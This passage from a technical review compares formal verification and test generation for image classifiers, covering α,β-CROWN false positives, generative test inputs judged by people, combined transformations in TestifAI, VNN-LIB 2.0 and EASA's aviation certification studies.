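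| Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the stand-in networks | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives found by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports a manual MNIST rate of 12.86%, but its counts give 11.4%. By either figure, the stand-in networks missed more than half of the false positives on MNIST, and they missed about three quarters on CIFAR-10, so they are a poor substitute for people. The manual rates are also rough, because they depend on the researchers' own judgement of smudged digits.

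Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual property is so strict that verifiers reject networks an expert would trust. Their second experiment suggests that the effect is small. They relaxed the property so that the network could give any label that the stand-ins accepted for the original picture. On the MNIST network in the table, this raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307 out of 993 pictures. For nearly all the others, α,β-CROWN found a different counterexample, and the manual check rejected only 22 of those 682. However, this network had no adversarial training and failed on most pictures, so real failures were easy to find. On a network that seldom fails, ambiguous pictures could make up a much larger share of the counterexamples.

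A genuine mistake on an altered picture is still not evidence that such a picture will ever turn up without an attacker.

### Pictures from test generators

Software testers have tried to get closer to real use by generating pictures that could plausibly occur. The simplest generators apply familiar transformations, such as blur in NOMOS, and require the label to stay the same. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) gives the example of a classifier distributed with the software library PyTorch that recognises a white shark in a picture but labels the mirror image "washbasin".

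Other generators aim for neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test picture has activated. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, also looks for pictures on which several networks disagree. Ahuja and colleagues cite early findings that higher coverage makes tests more likely to reveal misclassifications. Arif and colleagues, whose TestifAI framework predicts the effect of combined changes, cite later work that found no reliable connection, and they add that trying to increase coverage often produces less natural pictures. The analogy with code was always a bit strained, because a faulty line causes errors when it runs, whereas a misclassification usually comes from many units acting together, each of which earlier tests may already have activated.

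A third approach searches over latent vectors, the short lists of numbers from which a generative model produces images. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* that almost any typical latent vector produces an image that looks like a digit, whereas a random image of 28 by 28 pixels practically never does. Their generator also takes the desired label as an input, so each test comes with its expected answer. The search favours latent vectors that make the classifier uncertain and penalises those far from typical values, which produce unrealistic images.

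The main weakness of testing with generated images is that the expected label can be unclear. Byun and colleagues show a map of latent vectors in which the regions for 4 and 9 overlap, and an image generated from the overlap may look like both digits. A search for images that make the classifier uncertain tends to lead to such regions.

### What people said about the generated pictures

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge pictures of this kind. They compared diffusion models with variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and restore them, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network. For photographs with 150,528 pixel values, the latent vectors had 512 numbers for the autoencoder, 128 for the GAN and 16,384 for the diffusion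 model.

The same genetic search ran on all three. It started from a correctly classified picture and made 25 variants of the picture's latent vector. In each round it kept the ten variants with the smallest margin, then combined and altered them to make new ones, for up to 250 rounds. The search needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. With the larger of two step sizes, it found a misclassified picture from at least 97% of the starting pictures.

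The researchers then recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people looked at each picture and either named what it showed or said it did not belong to the task. A picture was valid if both recognised something from the task, and a useful test also had to show the class the search had started from. The table gives useful tests as a share of all misclassified pictures, for the larger step size.

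| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Altogether, 363 of 1,104 pictures were useful, so a tester who reported every one as a bug would have been wrong about two times in three. The true share may be somewhat higher, because pictures on which the two people disagreed did not count as valid. Results also varied widely. The diffusion model did badly on digits, possibly because it was trained on colour pictures, and very well on pizzas. The paper's text says it produced 32 times as many label-preserving pictures as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5. The diffusion model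 is slow, taking nearly two seconds per picture. A typical pizza search needed over 300 pictures, which takes about ten minutes if the model makes them one at a time.

These rates are far worse than the 5.7% and 11.4% of false positives among α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. The judges and the classifiers differed, but the main reason is surely that generators change images much more. A change of eight brightness steps seldom turns one thing into another, while moving through latent space often does. The verifiers' narrow task therefore makes their reported failures fairly trustworthy. A generator can find failures that no small pixel change would produce, but someone has to check the images to confirm that the failures are real.

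### Several changes at once

Ordinary transformations avoid much of this labelling work. Ahuja and colleagues discuss five testing techniques but ran experiments with only two, both on MNIST. One, mutation testing, deliberately damages the network to check whether the test images reveal the damage. The other transformed the images given to a network with 99.26% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 96.23% at a rotation setting of 30 degrees and to 57.04% at 90 degrees. Training on rotated digits raised the 90-degree figure to 98.45%, so a developer can act on such a result straight away.

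The reported accuracy on digits that are both rotated and shifted is 99.32%, higher than for either change alone, probably because two rows of the table were swapped. If so, the true figure for the milder combination is 87.33%, close to the 89.5% obtained by multiplying the accuracies for rotation (96.23%) and shifting (93.02%). For the stronger combination, the measured figure would be 39%, compared with a product of 42%.

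Arif and colleagues also start by multiplying accuracies. If a classifier keeps 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy under three separate changes that act independently, it should keep about 50% under all three. Because real changes often interact, TestifAI trains a small model on the results for single changes and pairs. The hardest test covered the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at least moderately severe, none of which were in the small model's training data. The model's estimate of average accuracy over these combinations was off by at most 11 percentage points across five tasks.

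Severe combinations of alterations can also make a picture unrecognisable, and a classifier's error on it then means little. TestifAI can filter out such combinations using the Kernel Inception Distance, an automatic score of how much a group of altered pictures differs statistically from the originals. For driving scenes, pictures with scores up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. On CIFAR-10, however, recognisable and unrecognisable pictures could have the same score, so setting the threshold still depends on human judgement.

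### Properties other than local robustness

Specialised verifiers have a narrower range than these generators, partly because of how people have used them. Alberti and colleagues complain that research still centres on local robustness, and that the common query language, VNN-LIB, encouraged this. Its first version could only describe limits on the inputs and outputs of a single network, so it could not require a compressed copy of a classifier to agree with the original, or describe one network passing its output to another. It also did not cover preprocessing. If a program rescales each picture before passing it to the network, a proof about the rescaled numbers may not establish the property the engineer intended.

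VNN-LIB 2.0 removes most of the limits on what users can write. Roy and colleagues added support for queries about several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers, and they gave every query a precise mathematical meaning. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, doesn't define the meaning of a network this precisely, so they kept that meaning in a separate, replaceable part of the standard. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track came with a version in the new language. Only four benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 problems, depended on it, and two of them use the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

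Another reply is that existing verifiers can already check much more than local robustness if someone rewrites the query. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, do this for properties that cover every possible input, including global robustness, fairness and monotonicity. Global robustness cannot simply require nearby pictures to have the same label. Any picture can turn into any other through a series of small steps, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label would pass. One workable version limits how much the scores may change:

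$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \max_j |f(x')_j - f(x)_j| \le \gamma$$

To check it, Boetius and Leue build a larger network. Its first part takes a picture $x$ and a list of changes, and produces the pair $x$ and $x'$. Two copies of the classifier process the pair, and a final part computes $\gamma$ minus the largest difference in scores. The added parts are exact, since ReLUs can express maximums and absolute values. The property holds if the output is never negative, which a standard verifier can check.

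The construction does not make the problem easy. For a 32 by 32 colour picture, the larger network has 6,144 inputs, and half of them can take any pixel value. Nearly every ReLU could therefore be either on or off, which is the worst case for bound propagation. Boetius and Leue say that specialised techniques are still necessary.

CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, performs this kind of rewriting automatically. One experiment used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on MNIST digits. CAISAR translated it into a neural network and passed it to the verifier PyRAT. SAVer, a tool made only for checking the robustness of support vector machines, gave the same answers on all ten pictures and was 350 to 550 times faster. Such direct comparisons of general and specialised tools, on the same model and property, are rare. CAISAR and PyRAT still finished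 in about 20 seconds per picture, which many users would accept.

On harder queries, the overhead determined whether the verifiers reached an answer. When CAISAR added input rescaling to ACAS Xu networks, the number of properties PyRAT settled fell from six of ten to two. The verifier nnenum settled seven of the ten and crashed on the other three. For a property of two networks in sequence, two of three tools timed out after an hour, and for a comparison of two networks, none reached an answer.

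### How large the verified networks are

Size is a more stubborn limit than the choice of property. The 2026 competition included these vision networks, with sizes as listed by Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Generator of driving scenes | up to 68 million | 5 |
| MetaRoom, indoor scenes | up to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
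| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |

The number of weights alone, without the last column, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The driving-scene generator has many weights but only five input ranges, which a tool can split as it can for ACAS Xu. VGG-16 has many weights and many inputs, and its benchmark has just 18 problems, with an average of 20 minutes for each.

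VGG-16 also dates from 2014. ViT-Base, a common mid-sized vision transformer, has about 86 million weights, over 1,000 times as many as the transformers in the competition. Meta's general-purpose vision model DINOv3, released in 2025, has versions with up to 7 billion weights, around 50 times as many as VGG-16. The specially designed networks that Hu and colleagues certified do reach this scale, and randomized smoothing also works at this scale if the owner deploys the vote. Neither helps much with a large model that is already in service and whose architecture is fixed, and proving how such a model behaves under small pixel changes usually isn't feasible.

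### Models that only testing can reach

General testing scales much better because each test only requires running the model. Arif and colleagues tested YOLOv11, a recent object detector, on driving scenes with every combination of three changes, each at six levels. Running every combination on 1,000 pictures would take 216,000 model runs, but TestifAI needed about 58,000. A detector a hundred times larger would need no more runs, although each would take longer.

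Methods that need only a model's outputs are most clearly useful for closed models. VeriVis could check commercial image services without their weights, and a user of NOMOS could write similar tests for any service that returns a label. Many products also include steps outside the network, such as cropping, compression, and rules for combining several video frames. A tester can check the product's final output without translating these steps into a format that a verifier accepts.

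A specialised verifier may exist for a model that is not a neural network, but users can't count on it. CAISAR handles boosted decision trees through a separate set of tools. SAVer is fast, but according to Alberti and colleagues it no longer seems to be in active development. For a product that will be in service for ten years, a somewhat slower tool that is still maintained may be the better choice.

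Arif and colleagues suggest using tests to find the conditions in which a model is weak, then proving worst-case guarantees for selected cases. This seems sensible where the network is small enough for such proofs, though they did not try it.

### Aircraft bearings and the regulator

Aviation offers a detailed example of proofs as evidence for certification. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) study, published in April 2023. Its convolutional network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment and does not classify images. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. The versions in VNN-COMP have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs, fewer than many MNIST classifiers have.

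The engineers checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. A stable network's estimate changes only slightly when its inputs do. Monotonicity means, for instance, that the estimated life must not rise when a sign of wear gets stronger:

$$x'_i \ge x_i \text{, other inputs equal} \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') \le f(x)$$

As written, the requirement compares two unknown inputs. The engineers instead took $x$ from the test data, one point at a time. This makes $f(x)$ a known number and turns the requirement into a simple limit on one output, which an ordinary verifier can handle. They combined fast bounds with a search for counterexamples by simulation. The guarantee holds only around the chosen test points, as with local robustness.

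Monotonicity is a meaningful engineering requirement, and the team could state it because wear has a known direction. The pixels of a photograph have no such direction, so ForMuLA's success with richer properties would be hard to repeat for an image classifier. EASA also reports that the tools need to scale better, and lists models with high-dimensional inputs as future work. Durand and colleagues obtained only a small share of proofs for their runway classifier, which suggests that much development is still needed.

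Sources differ on how strongly the regulator supports formal methods. Cofer (2023), presenting the project for Collins, describes them as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives, and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation bodies are advocating them. EASA's own, more careful summary states that formal methods can help to assess a model against objectives in its machine learning guidance, but that the ForMuLA report recommends no specific methods or tools.

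A later EASA project, MLEAP, involved Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. It covered questions relevant to vision systems, including whether the data represent the conditions of use, whether a model generalises beyond them, and how robust it is. EASA used the first findings in the second issue of its guidance and says the final report will support its rulemaking on AI. The *MLEAP Final Report* still describes efficient and practicable means of compliance as an area for research, so a manufacturer submitting a proof about a vision system would also have to argue that the proved property is the right one.
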